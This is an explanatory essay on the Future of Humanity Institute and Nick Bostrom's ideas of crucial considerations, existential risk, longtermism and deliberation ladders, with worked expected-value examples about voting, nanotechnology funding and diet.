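# Crucial considerations and the founding of macrostrategy as a research discipline

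## The Oxford institute and the ideas it started from

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a small research group at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and led it until it closed on 16 April 2024. It was part of the Faculty of Philosophy, though its researchers also came from computer science, mathematics and economics. The group is known for two linked ideas, crucial considerations and macrostrategy. A crucial consideration is an argument or fact that overturns an earlier conclusion about where to direct effort. Macrostrategy is the study of how present-day actions may connect to long-term outcomes for humanity. In its closing statement, FHI said that one of its major contributions was showing that rigorous research on such large questions was possible.

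The money came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist. In 2005 he gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history, and a small portion paid for Bostrom's institute, according to the journalist Tom Ough in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. The first grant covered a few people for three years. Institute legend says that Bostrom won Martin over at a donors' dinner, but Ough (2025) reports in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that Bostrom insists there was no single turning point. A private patron mattered because the institute was unlikely to get money from the usual sources. Academic funders like research that already has prestige, a track record and a clear disciplinary home, and FHI had none of these, writes Anders Sandberg (2024), one of Bostrom's first hires, in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*.

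### Early interests

The Future of Humanity Institute started with three salaried researchers besides its director. Its first web page listed four research programmes. Two were about human enhancement, the use of medicine and technology to raise people's abilities above the normal range, and the others covered global catastrophic risks and the effects of radical future technologies. The institute's first major project, ENHANCE (2006–2008), was also about human enhancement. The European Union funded it, and the Oxford team worked on the part about memory, attention and other mental capacities.

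Sandberg recalls that this portfolio gradually settled into three interests: enhancement and other technologies that could change the human condition, catastrophic risks to humanity's future, and how to think well about such uncertain matters. He wrote this nineteen years later, so his account deserves some caution, but the Oxford Martin School's *Understanding the future of humanity* (2008), a notice for an interview with Bostrom, lists the same three topics.

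The interest in method is the least obvious of these. For example, physicists had tried to show that particle accelerators could not destroy the planet. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg pointed out that if any such argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, the chance of a mistake in the theory, the model or the arithmetic is probably much larger, so the figure is a poor guide to the actual risk.

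In the institute's first progress report, in April 2006, Bostrom explained how it chose its questions. It would work on those open to analysis where new insight would bring the "greatest payoff in terms of improving humanity's ability to navigate its future". This rule didn't tie the institute to a discipline, and it implied dropping topics that no longer promised enough benefit. The institute dropped enhancement around 2010, when its likely impact had come to look minor compared with that of catastrophic risk and artificial intelligence. Sandberg admits, though, that in the early years the staff sometimes did less relevant research just to pay the bills, so their publications from that period are an imperfect guide to what they thought mattered most.

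The rule is also incomplete, because ranking questions by payoff requires a way to measure payoff when nobody knows how things will turn out. How to set priorities became one of the institute's earliest topics of discussion.

### Expected value and utilitarianism

The standard measure is expected value: the average of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a donor can afford either a clinic or a research project. The clinic will certainly save 10 lives. The research has a 1 in 100 chance of saving 2,000 lives and otherwise achieves nothing, so its expected value is

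0.01 × 2,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 20 lives.

By this measure the research is twice as good as the clinic, even though 99 times out of 100 it will save nobody. Now suppose the donor learns that the research also has a 2 in 100 chance of causing an accident that kills 1,500 people. The sum becomes

0.01 × 2,000 − 0.02 × 1,500 = −10 lives.

The donor made no mistake in the first calculation, but one further fact has changed the project's sign from positive to negative, meaning that more of it is bad by the donor's standard. The donor should now hope that nobody funds it.

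To calculate expected value, one has to choose what to count. The example counted lives, and a company might count profit. Utilitarianism offers a general answer for ethics. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who has written on the long-term future, divided it into three parts on the podcast Clearer Thinking. The first is that the right thing to do is whatever does the most good. The second is that goodness comes down to what is good for individual sentient beings. The third is a theory of what is good for an individual, which might be feeling good, getting what one wants, or living a life that contains certain valuable things. Utilitarians normally add up well-being with equal weight for everyone, so a benefit to a stranger or someone far away counts as much as the same benefit to anyone else. It matters a great deal whether this also holds for people who live far in the future.

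### Existential risk

Bostrom had worked on human extinction before he had an institute. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he sorted dangers by scope (how many people they threaten) and intensity (how badly). Scope can be personal, local or global, and intensity can be endurable or terminal. A terminal outcome either kills its victims or permanently cripples their prospects. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

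A world war fought with conventional weapons does not count as an existential risk, and neither does a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from either. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan might be terminal for the cities it hit but not for humankind.

The reference to potential widens the concept well beyond extinction. If people lived on for ever but technological development stopped for good, that too would be an existential disaster by Bostrom's definition. Giving up technology therefore cannot be the safe choice, and Bostrom concludes that without technology the chance of avoiding existential disaster would be nil. The definition thus includes a substantive claim about value. The potential he had in mind in 2002 was a "posthuman" civilisation of beings with far greater abilities and longer lives than ours. A reader who does not find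 that prospect attractive can accept everything he writes about extinction and still object to this wider definition.

Existential risks differ from other risks in practice because nobody can learn from them by trial and error. People learned to manage fires, epidemics and car crashes because most of those who went through them survived and could change the rules. People also have weak incentives to reduce existential risk, since a reduction benefits everyone whether or not they helped pay for it.

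Bostrom's subjective opinion was that it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25%. The paper supports this with a survey of scenarios and some indirect arguments, but does not calculate the figure from them. But he argued, by simple expected-value reasoning, that even a probability of about 1% would deserve very serious attention because so much is at stake. He also proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "okay" outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster.

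### Effective altruism and cause priority

Effective altruism is a movement and field of research that tries to find the best ways of doing good and act on them. It developed in Oxford a few years after FHI, partly within the institute. Toby Ord, a researcher there, had been persuaded by the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that if you would ruin a coat to pull a drowning child from a pond, you should be equally willing to spend the price of the coat on saving a child far away. According to Ough, Ord met William MacAskill, then a graduate student, in 2009, and the two set up Giving What We Can, a charity whose members give 10% of their income to charities they judge effective.

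Singer's argument is about how much to give, but Ord's research suggested that the choice of recipient matters at least as much. He found that health programmes in poor countries differed in cost-effectiveness by many orders of magnitude, so a donor who didn't compare them could easily lose 99% of the good the same money might have done.

Ord was comparing programmes within a single field. Comparing whole fields in the same way, such as global poverty and nuclear war, gives each broad problem a cause priority, which is its rank when people allocate money and work. The rank depends on how much difference extra money or work would make, as well as on how bad the problem is. Bostrom had already made this point in a 2002 footnote. World peace was a worthy goal, he argued, but a million dollars spent on it would make little difference, whereas the same sum could vastly increase the amount of research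 on existential risk because there was so little of it. FHI later applied much the same test to its own agenda. In 2016 its website described the questions it pursued as critically important for humanity's future, unduly neglected, and open to some useful new insight.

Rankings of this kind depend on how good the underlying estimates are and on whose interests are counted. A donor who counts only people alive today may well put malaria near the top, but the order can change completely if the donor also counts everyone who might live later.

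### Longtermism

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Its moral premise is that the well-being of future people matters as much as that of people alive today. It also rests on the empirical premise that some actions today can foreseeably make the distant future go better. Supporters disagree about which actions those are. Thomas Sittler's *The expected value of the long-term future* describes a cluster of related positions, in which some authors want to steer how our descendants develop, others to prevent extinction or existential disaster more broadly, and others to prevent severe suffering.

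The moral premise matters because economists often give future benefits less weight the further off they are. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for about 1/21,000 of a life today, so the distant future barely affects the total. At a rate of zero, that life counts in full, and since there may be very many such lives, the future can far outweigh the present.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, argued that on many theories of value even small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value. One passage gives numbers. On assumptions that Bostrom calls conservative, which leave out space colonisation and minds running on computers, an existential catastrophe would cost more than the value of 10¹⁶ human lives. Lower its probability by a millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸, and the expected gain is

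10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or a hundred million lives.

In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad quotes this passage at the start of a series arguing that such estimates are inflated. The multiplication is correct, so any inflation must come from the inputs. Bostrom raised a further worry about the method itself under the name "Pascal's mugging". Multiplying tiny probabilities by huge values can lead to choices that look plainly foolish. Sandberg concedes that this worry bears on whether it is rational to study the more exotic existential risks.

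### What changes when every future life counts

A donor who wants fewer children to die of malaria can read trials, compare charities, and find out within a few years whether the money helped. Someone planning an ordinary good life has even more guidance. Bostrom (2014) points out in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* that billions of people have tried it before, and that evolution may have roughly fitted our wants to what our surroundings can supply.

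Very little of that experience helps a person who counts all future lives equally. Most of those lives would be lived in conditions that nobody has seen, after inventions that do not yet exist and perhaps far from Earth. The person will not learn of a mistake in time to correct it. It also becomes doubtful whether things usually considered good, such as faster technological progress, are good overall. Faster progress brings cures and wealth sooner, and a health ministry has little reason to look further, but a longtermist has to ask whether it also brings dangerous inventions before the defences against them. If it does, progress that is good for everyone now alive could be bad on the whole.

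Errors of this kind are more serious at a large scale. Most people do not think raising a thousand children is a thousand times better than raising one, so the size of the far future has only a limited effect on their plans. But a utilitarian's concern grows in proportion to the number of lives at stake, so a small mistake about a very large future can outweigh all the good done in the near term.

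Even the goal of doing the most good can become unclear. If the universe contains infinitely many happy lives, saving a million more leaves the total infinite, so the goal doesn't favor any action without a way to compare infinite amounts. A charity that hands out bed nets can safely ignore this problem, but Bostrom thinks a consistent utilitarian has to address it because there is some chance that the universe really is like that.

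Governments handle hard questions about value by pursuing proxies, such as higher output, lower unemployment, and perhaps less inequality and a cleaner environment. None of these is the same as moral goodness, but long experience suggests that they tend to go along with it. No proxy for the very long run has a comparable record. In 2014 Bostrom still proposed Maxipok, which he defended as a reasonable starting point that would sometimes give the wrong answer. It remains in dispute. *Beyond Existential Risk (2026)* rejects it as the sole priority even for altruists who give all times equal weight, arguing that many actions can shape the long-term future without changing existential risk, so following the rule can lead to harmful decisions.

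## What a crucial consideration is

Maxipok, like any rule of thumb, depends on beliefs about how the world works, so missing a single crucial consideration can make it harmful.

### Origin of the term

According to the entry *Crucial consideration* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, the term comes from *Technological revolutions* (Bostrom, 2007), a chapter in a book on nanotechnology. Bostrom asked how anyone can judge the ethics of a new technology early on, when its long-term effects are unpredictable and it may reshape culture and perhaps human nature.

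He had given some historical examples a year earlier in *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions* (2006). Farming led to larger populations and much faster cultural development, but at first people ate and lived worse than before. Printing helped bring about the scientific revolution and mass literacy, but a few centuries later people used an improved version of it to print *Mein Kampf*. Nobody involved at the start of either development could have calculated the sum of such effects.

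Near the end of the 2007 chapter, Bostrom suggested that even the most careful attempts to improve the world might be pushing it the wrong way, because there may be some crucial consideration that everyone has ignored. If people thought of it and gave it its due weight, they would conclude that their efforts so far had been "orthogonal or worse" to the right direction. The phrase covers both wasted effort (orthogonal, or at right angles) and harmful effort, a distinction Bostrom still makes on his website. The words "due weight" exclude a bad argument that happens to persuade a lot of people.

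The Future of Humanity Institute used the term for years before it became common among effective altruists. *Competition* (2011), a notice to philosophy students, advertised a £2,000 prize for the best two-page plan for a doctoral thesis on a crucial consideration for humanity's future. When the institute ran the contest again, it defined crucial considerations as "questions or ideas that could decisively change one's entire approach to an issue" (Future of Humanity Institute, 2014). Its examples included population ethics, world government and human extinction. This is a loose use of the term, since a question cannot change anyone's approach until somebody has at least a partial answer to it.

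### The definitions of 2014

In his July 2014 talk on wise philanthropy, Bostrom gave three definitions, and described two of them as his own earlier attempts:

- a consideration that would overturn people's conclusions about where to direct their efforts, if they took it into account (an earlier attempt);
- an idea or argument that might plausibly reveal the need for a major change of direction or priority, and not just a small correction (also an earlier attempt);
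- "a consideration that radically changes the expected value of pursuing some high-level subgoal".

A high-level subgoal is a broad aim that someone pursues as a means to an ultimate goal. For example, a person whose ultimate goal is to do the most good might try to speed up economic growth, and fund a particular laboratory for that reason. Discovering that the laboratory is badly run would affect only that grant, while discovering that faster growth is harmful would affect every grant the person made to promote growth.

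The expected-value definition can be written in symbols. Let G be the subgoal, K everything the person has taken into account so far, and c the new consideration. V(o) is the value of an outcome o, compared with what would happen if nobody pursued G. Before the person thinks of c, the value of pursuing G is

EV(G | K) = Σ P(o | G, K) × V(o),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes and P is the probability of each. Afterwards it is

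EV(G | K, c) = Σ P(o | G, K, c) × V(o).

The consideration c is crucial for G if these two numbers differ radically. V is the same in both lines because Bostrom assumes that the standard of evaluation stays fixed while beliefs about the world change. Someone who changes the standard, for example by giving up utilitarianism for a morality of rights, has no common unit for comparing the old value of G with the new one. Bostrom therefore offers the expected-value definition only within utilitarianism, and uses the informal wordings when utilitarianism itself is in question.

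Some cases also fit one definition but not another. Suppose a donor values one programme at 100 and another at 98, and then learns something that lowers the better one to 97. This overturns the donor's conclusion about where to give, but no expected value has changed radically. If the donor instead learns that the programme valued at 100 is really worth 10,000, its expected value has changed radically, but the donor still funds the same programme.

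### Reversal, change of scale and loss of confidence

A consideration can change the value of a subgoal radically in several ways, and the right response is different for each.

The simplest kind of crucial consideration is a reversal. Suppose a hiker plans to walk 10 km to a hut and then notices that the map is upside down. The planned walk leads directly away from the hut, so it gives −10 km of progress instead of +10. Most of the hiker's earlier work is still useful because the map is accurate, so the hiker only has to turn round.

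Reversals can come from very small probabilities. Suppose that analysts value a programme at +100, in whatever unit they use for good done. Somebody then points out that it also adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would destroy 1,000,000 units. The programme is now worth

100 − 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 100 − 1,000 = −900.

If the analysts had spent months of sound work refining their first estimate from 100 to 120, it would have made almost no difference, since the programme would still be worth −880. The programme breaks even at an added risk of 100 ÷ 1,000,000, or 1 in 10,000, and any higher risk makes it harmful. Few people can tell a risk of 1 in 10,000 from no risk. When the possible loss is very large, whether a project does more good than harm can therefore depend on a number that nobody can estimate well.

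Bostrom gives a deliberately mundane example of a possible reversal. A secretary in Oxford's computer science department sets up a mailing list so that staff no longer have to type in each address. This takes little effort and saves everyone time, but its main long-term effect might be to speed up AI research slightly. Bostrom thought it would be better if AI arrived somewhat later than it otherwise would, and on that view the secretary may well have made the world worse in expectation. The example depends on a disputed opinion about AI, and Bostrom did not try to estimate the size of either effect, so it shows only how a reversal could happen.

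A change of scale alters how much is at stake but not the direction. Bostrom's example is whether insects are sentient. There are so many insects that, if they can feel, the effects of human policies on them might outweigh the effects on people and farm animals. He claimed only that the answer is not obvious and could matter a great deal. He raised the same possibility about subprocesses inside AI systems, which might run in huge numbers.

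Some invented figures show how the numbers could come to dominate. A farming programme makes 1,000 people better off by one unit each, for a total of 1,000. It also affects 10 billion insects. Suppose there is a 1% chance that insects are sentient and that, if they are, the programme changes each one's life by a ten-thousandth of a unit. The expected size of that effect is

10,000,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.0001 = 10,000 units,

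which is ten times the benefit to people. Whether these units count for or against the programme depends on whether it makes the insects' lives better or worse, and the fact that they can feel does not settle that.

For this reason, insect sentience is a clear example of a change of scale only for the subgoal of improving insects' lives. The value of that subgoal goes from nothing to possibly more than anything a donor could do for people. Helping the 1,000 people is still worth 1,000, but it may no longer be the best use of the money. The result also depends on the fixed standard. Learning that insects can suffer changes the sum for a classical utilitarian, who already counts all pleasure and suffering, but not for someone who counts only human welfare.

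Bostrom opened his 2014 talk with a case of the remaining kind, in which people lose confidence in everything they had worked out. A hiker with a map and compass is making sensible small decisions, such as how much water to pour away to lighten the load without running out. The hiker then sees that the magnet in the compass has come loose, so the needle could be pointing in any direction and the effort spent reading it precisely was wasted.

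The broken compass gives the hiker no reason to go the opposite way. If every direction is equally likely, progress towards the destination and away from it cancel out on average, so a 10 km walk along the needle has an expected value of 0 km. That is a radical drop from +10, so Bostrom's definition covers it. But the same expected value can call for different responses. A hiker who learns that a path runs in a circle also expects 0 km of progress, and should abandon the path. The hiker with the broken compass might still be going the right way, and has good reason to stop and look for a landmark. Philosophers also disagree about whether someone this ignorant should assign equal probabilities at all, which bears on the problem of cluelessness.

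### Components

Bostrom calls an argument, idea or piece of data a crucial consideration component if it is not crucial by itself but has a substantial probability of playing a central role in a crucial consideration. He says people typically find such a component intriguing and possibly important but don't know what to make of it.

Suppose one researcher finds that the programme worth +100 will spread a certain laboratory technique to hundreds of new sites, which sounds harmless or even beneficial. A researcher in another field, who has never heard of the programme, finds that the technique makes a certain kind of accident more likely. Neither researcher would change the estimate of +100 because of their own finding. Together, the findings imply the added risk of 0.1 percentage points, which lowers the programme's value to −900.

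Components give researchers a reason to follow up curious findings that have no practical use yet, and to talk to people in other fields. But almost any idea might become important when combined with the right other idea, so a researcher could defend almost any project on these grounds. Bostrom's slides guard against this by requiring a "substantial probability" of becoming important. The EA Forum definition requires only that the consideration have the potential to become crucial, which excludes very little.

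The slides also list areas that might still contain crucial considerations or components, including insects, aliens, the possibility that we live in a simulation, and information hazards (harms from spreading true information). Bostrom did not sort the list into considerations and components. Sorting them in advance is often impossible, because whether an idea is a component depends on what other people will discover.

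### How it differs from neighbouring concepts

Effective Altruism Concepts' *The importance of crucial considerations* defines an ordinary consideration as information that can change our view of at least one intervention or focus area. A crucial consideration is likely to cause a major shift, so the difference is one of degree. The hiker's question about water and the correction from 100 to 120 are both ordinary considerations.

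The same page justifies the search for crucial considerations by the value of information, a standard idea in decision theory. The value of information is how much better a person can expect to do by learning something before choosing. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 5% chance that the programme carries the hidden risk and is worth −900, and a 95% chance that it doesn't and is worth 100. Funding it now has an expected value of

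0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 900 = 50.

If a study could settle the matter first, the donor would fund the programme in the good case and do nothing in the bad one, for an expected value of 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 0 = 95. The study is therefore worth up to 95 − 50 = 45 units.

The 45 units are the value of the study, calculated before anyone knows the result, whereas a crucial consideration is something the study might find. The study is well worth paying for even though it has a 95% chance of finding no hidden risk. If the donor learns of the risk after irrecoverably spending the money, the news has no value for this decision, however radically it changes the estimate. The calculation also requires the donor to name the risk and give it a probability, so it cannot include an idea that nobody has had.

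In a disagreement, a crux is a point that would change one side's conclusion if that side changed its mind about it. If two donors disagree about the programme only because one of them believes in the hidden risk, their crux is whether that risk exists. A crucial consideration doesn't require a disagreement, and the cases that worry Bostrom most are those in which everyone agrees on the wrong conclusion. A crux can also be trivial, as when two friends disagree about where to eat because they disagree about which restaurant is open.

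The closest concept in philosophy is the defeater. In epistemology, the theory of knowledge, a defeater is a reason that takes away the justification for a belief. Some defeaters are evidence that the belief is false, while others show that the original evidence doesn't support it. A person who believes a wall is red because it looks red may learn that a red lamp is shining on it. The wall may still be red, but its appearance no longer supports the belief. Learning that the compass is broken undermines a belief in the same way, while learning that the map is upside down is evidence that a belief about direction is false. Insect sentience fits less well, because a donor can keep every belief about how much a programme helps people and still find that something else matters more. Defeaters can also apply to beliefs that have no bearing on how anyone should direct their efforts, such as the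 belief about the wall.

### Objections to the definition

Bostrom does not specify whether a change of 20% is enough to count as "radical", or whether to measure the change as a proportion or in absolute terms. Proportions give odd results near zero, where a rise from 1 to 3 triples the value of something that hardly matters.

A defender can reply that the concept doesn't need a cut-off, because we can measure how much a consideration matters. The loss from ignoring c is the value, in light of c, of the best option available minus the value, also in light of c, of the option the person would otherwise have chosen. For the programme with the hidden risk, doing nothing is worth 0 and the old choice is worth −900, so the loss is 900. For the donor choosing between programmes worth 98 and 97, the loss is 1. People can then argue about the size of the loss without setting an exact threshold for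 "crucial", just as they use "large" or "urgent" without one.

A drawback of this reply is that it replaces Bostrom's expected-value definition with one closer to his older wording about overturned conclusions. If a donor learns that a programme already at the top of the list is worth 10,000 rather than 100, ignoring the news loses nothing unless the donor could have put more money into it.

Another objection is that the label depends on what a person already believed. News of the hidden risk is crucial for a donor who was about to fund the programme, but not for one who had already turned it down. Under the older wordings, an equally important discovery that confirmed the first donor's plan would not count as crucial. The term can therefore give the impression that important insights usually overturn plans, partly because it leaves out the insights that confirm them.

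The dependence on prior beliefs is not a serious defect in itself, because how much any evidence matters depends on what else a person knows. The notation makes this explicit by including K. So a claim that something "is a crucial consideration" is incomplete until the speaker specifies for whom and for which subgoal. A list of crucial considerations without a stated starting point also cannot show how often careful thought changes conclusions, because it omits the cases in which careful thought changed nothing.

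A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 29*, an online reading group's post about the last chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, drew the more demanding conclusion that if crucial considerations run counter to what we already feel certain about, we should seek out other opinions on exactly those matters. The reader asked how anyone could do this without having to consider crackpot theories. The premise is too strong, since people can direct large amounts of money based on a conclusion they are quite unsure of. But the difficulty is real, because the definition specifies what an idea would do if it received its due weight and doesn't help us decide how much weight an unfamiliar idea deserves.

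### Why only limited reasoners need the concept

An argument leads by steps from things a person already accepts to something new. A reasoner with perfect logic and unlimited time would already have taken all such steps, so no argument could change its estimates. In the notation, if c follows from K, then EV(G | K, c) = EV(G | K).

New observations could still change them, sometimes by a lot. But the perfect reasoner would have listed every possible observation beforehand, with a probability and a planned response for each. The donor who considers a study has done this on a small scale. The estimate of 50 is the average of 100 and −900, weighted by their probabilities, so it already allows for bad news from the study. The donor who never thought of the hidden risk has an estimate of 100, which makes no allowance for it.

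Bostrom makes a similar comparison with chess. A player who could calculate every line of play to the end of the game would never be surprised by a good reply. Real players and chess programs look ahead perhaps a dozen moves, counting both sides, and then judge the position by rough signs such as the number of pieces left and the safety of the king. They can therefore choose a line that looks winning at the twelfth move but loses the queen at the thirteenth.

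People who plan for the distant future also have to stop calculating early, and they may suspect that they stopped just short of an important argument. The suspicion alone does not tell them which way to adjust. But if they expect the next argument to lower an estimate on average, the estimate is already too high. So if programmes that looked as good as this one have usually turned out worse on closer study, the donor should lower the 100 now, before anyone has found the reason.

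## Deliberation ladders, in which each new argument reverses the last

Sometimes a new argument reverses a conclusion, and then another reverses it back. Bostrom calls this a deliberation ladder, meaning a sequence of crucial considerations about the same high-level subgoal that point in opposing directions. His 2014 talk contained two, one about voting and one about nanotechnology. He offered them as illustrations and didn't want to discuss them at length. The individual steps are still worth checking, because reversals produced by weak arguments would show only that such arguments are easy to find.

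The lighter of the two ladders is about whether to vote. A voter first reasons that they should vote to help the better candidate win. But one vote almost never decides an election, so they should do something more useful. Yet the result affects millions of people, so even a chance of one in several million of casting the deciding vote justifies a trip to the polling station. However, a vote can matter only if the election is close, and in a close election about half the voters back the wrong candidate. So either the candidates are about equally good, or voters judge them so badly that a vote carries almost no information. The voter replies that they judge better than most people, then remembers that nearly everyone believes this about themselves. Later steps consider the value of the voter's time and the opinions of their friends. Bostrom's slides list ten steps and leave the eleventh blank.

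### The nanotechnology ladder

The nanotechnology here is atomically precise manufacturing, a proposed way of building large objects from very small parts with atomic precision. Several of the arguments come from Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), an early book on the idea. Bostrom's slides call the technology "X-Tech" because the same reasoning could apply to any invention with large benefits and large dangers.

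The first argument on the ladder is that society should fund nanotechnology because it could improve medicine, manufacturing and clean energy. This assumes that the technology is possible and that money would bring it closer. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that looked into the field, found no scientific consensus on whether it is feasible in principle. Since then, *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) has described building carbon structures on a silicon surface with a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument that can move single atoms, but this is still very far from a factory. If the mature technology turns out to be impossible, every argument on the ladder fails, since there will be no benefits or dangers.

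Bostrom's second argument, which reverses the first, is that nanotechnology might produce new weapons of mass destruction that threaten humanity's survival, so nobody should fund it. The premise is that the expected harm from these weapons outweighs all the benefits. Open Philanthropy gives this premise some support, as its investigators thought that nanofactories could cheaply make drones, centrifuges for enriching uranium, and more nanofactories.

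Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, dispute the premise. They argue that most states want precise, low-yield weapons, and that making these cheaper could help the United States and Russia give up nuclear weapons. They also doubt that an arms race is inevitable, since only about ten countries have built nuclear weapons and only two of those ran an open-ended race. They tentatively expect the military effects to be good overall, partly because few rogue groups want to cause global destruction. However, even one such group could be enough to threaten human survival.

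The third argument is that refusing to fund the research might not keep these weapons out of the world, because if nanotechnology is possible, somebody will develop it sooner or later. If responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will get there first, so responsible people should fund it after all. The first premise is what Bostrom calls the technological completion conjecture: unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The second premise, which Drexler defended at length, is that holding back changes who develops the technology first. A scientist who abstains changes nothing, he wrote, because "others will carry the work forward", and a national ban would open the way for a more repressive state. He thought a worldwide ban would be almost impossible to verify,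 since ordinary biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps and a dangerous laboratory could be tiny.

One can accept that the technology will come eventually and still reject the conclusion, because "eventually" can be a long time. Small hot-air paper lanterns probably flew more than 1,500 years before the first manned balloon flew in 1783. It is also unclear who the irresponsible rivals are, because Open Philanthropy found no focused effort anywhere to develop atomically precise manufacturing. And an inevitable technology can still arrive at a better or worse time. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a research non-profit, accepts that people cannot prevent superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) but proposes delaying it until 2040 so that the world is ready.

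Bostrom's fourth argument, also about timing, is that the responsible side is already ahead, so extra funding would only bring the technology sooner and leave less time to prepare for its dangers. This assumes that the lead is safe and that a faster programme reduces preparation time. Drexler's book gives reason to doubt both. He wanted the democracies to have a lead "comfortable enough for us to proceed with caution", and feared that a side in danger of losing the race would panic. Extra funding could widen the lead, and the leader could then use the added time for safety work just before finishing. Bostrom accepts this reasoning for AI, where he would like the front-runner to be many years ahead so that it can slow down at the end. Whether extra funding leaves more or less time to prepare therefore depends on what the leader does with its lead.

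According to the fifth argument, waiting does not give people more time to prepare. Hardly anyone is preparing for nanotechnology, and serious preparation will begin only once a massive project is under way. The earlier such a project starts, the less existing technology it can build on and the longer it will take. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project launched today would take 30 years, while one launched in 20 years would take only 15. The later project would finish in year 35, five years after the earlier one, but it would leave 15 years for preparation instead of 30. So the responsible side should start at once and push as hard as it can.

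The argument fails if people can prepare before the project starts. Open Philanthropy's investigators thought policy research might achieve little until experts agree that the technology is feasible, which supports Bostrom's premise. But the specialists they consulted thought anyone watching the field closely was extremely unlikely to be surprised by a sudden jump in dangerous capabilities, unless it came from a secret project. If so, governments could begin preparing when they saw the early signs. The argument also assumes that every year of preparation is equally useful. If nobody knows for the first 15 years what the machines will look like, 30 years of preparation may be worth little more than 15.

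The sixth argument is that superintelligence or ubiquitous surveillance might arrive before nanotechnology and remove much of its danger. Both are dangerous too, but by the completion conjecture humanity will have to face them anyway, so it can only choose the order. Bostrom concluded that superintelligence should come first, because it could deal with the risks of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology could not deal with the risks of AI. On this reasoning, people should oppose extra funding for nanotechnology.

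But Umbrello and Baum point out that this assumes nanotechnology would do more harm than good without an AI to guide it. They add that early nanotechnology might reduce AI risk by making reckless AI projects easier to find. On balance, though, they expect it to make AI more dangerous, because faster computers could speed up AI's self-improvement and leave people less time to train it to behave well. That part of their analysis supports Bostrom's order.

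It is also doubtful that superintelligence would remove the danger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists nanotechnology among the destructive technologies that could follow from very advanced AI. If so, developing AI first might bring nanotechnology sooner, and the danger would depend largely on who controlled the AI.

A person who accepts the preferred order could also try to secure it by speeding up AI. Bostrom did not want this. According to *Superintelligence 27*, another post by the online reading group on his book, he thought that remaining in the present situation carried little risk compared with the transition to AI. He conceded that someone who expected nanotechnology to cause extinction soon might want to try AI as early as possible.

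The seventh and last argument is about tactics. A small group that opposes funding has little chance of changing a national budget. Nanotechnology researchers will dislike the group for trying, and other scientists may think it anti-science. It will then find it harder to win safeguards, where it might have made a difference. So it should not oppose the funding. Drexler had warned in 1986 that attempts at suppression would alienate concerned researchers and start fights between potential allies. The tactical argument depends on the group being small and its opposition being public, so it does not apply to a finance ministry that quietly declines to fund a programme.

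The seventh and last argument has no bearing on whether faster progress in nanotechnology is good. A person can want slower progress, as Bostrom tentatively did elsewhere in the talk, and still decide not to campaign for it. The ladder looks more unstable than it is because the question changes from whether to add funding, to whether to launch a huge project at once, to whether to oppose funding in public. Someone who neither adds funding nor campaigns against it is following both the fourth and seventh arguments.

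### A ladder about diet

Effective altruists also discuss a shorter ladder. An altruist becomes vegan out of concern for animals in factory farms. The altruist then encounters an old argument, known as the logic of the larder, that buying meat causes farmers to raise animals that would otherwise never have lived. Eating meat now seems acceptable, or even good. Later the altruist comes to believe that raising more farm animals is bad because their lives contain more suffering than happiness, and becomes vegan again.

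Both reversals here depend on one unknown number, the value *w* of a farm animal's life to the animal living it. If a person's diet causes farmers to raise 100 extra animals, the effect is 100 × *w*. The larder argument assumes that *w* is positive, and the reply is that *w* is negative. An altruist who first asked whether a typical farm animal's life is worth living could have skipped the middle step. The larder argument also depends on the moral premise that creating an additional happy life is good, which one could deny.

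The ladder could continue. Meat production also affects the number of animals that eat other animals, the climate in which wild animals live, and public attitudes to animals' moral status. Any of these effects could in principle matter more than the effect on farm animals.

### Why utilitarians meet so many ladders

Bostrom thinks that deliberation ladders are particularly likely when someone tries to be a thoroughgoing utilitarian, and he suggested four possible reasons.

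One explanation is that people have long experience of pursuing ordinary goals but none of the far future, which contains most of what a utilitarian cares about. This helps to explain the nanotechnology ladder but not the voting one, since people have voted for centuries. Voters lack feedback, because nobody finds out whether their vote made the world better. Similarly, nobody who gives up meat sees which animals farmers decided not to raise. A lack of feedback therefore explains the three ladders better than inexperience with the far future does.

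Bostrom also points to the difficulty of stating the utilitarian goal, for example in a universe that may contain infinite value. None of the arguments about voting or nanotechnology involves infinite values. The diet ladder fits this explanation better, because it depends partly on whether extra happy lives count as a benefit. But an unclear goal would normally prevent people from reaching a verdict at all, rather than cause them to reach one and then reverse it.

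His third suggestion is that humanity may be fairly close to a pivotal period in history, such as the arrival of superintelligence. People living near such a period might have special opportunities to influence the long-term future. They can see some of what will shape that future, but they are too far from the pivotal period for the best course of action to be obvious. This fits the argument that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology, which would have little force if superintelligence were a thousand years away. The suggestion is irrelevant to voting and diet, and it will not persuade anyone who doubts that the present is so special.

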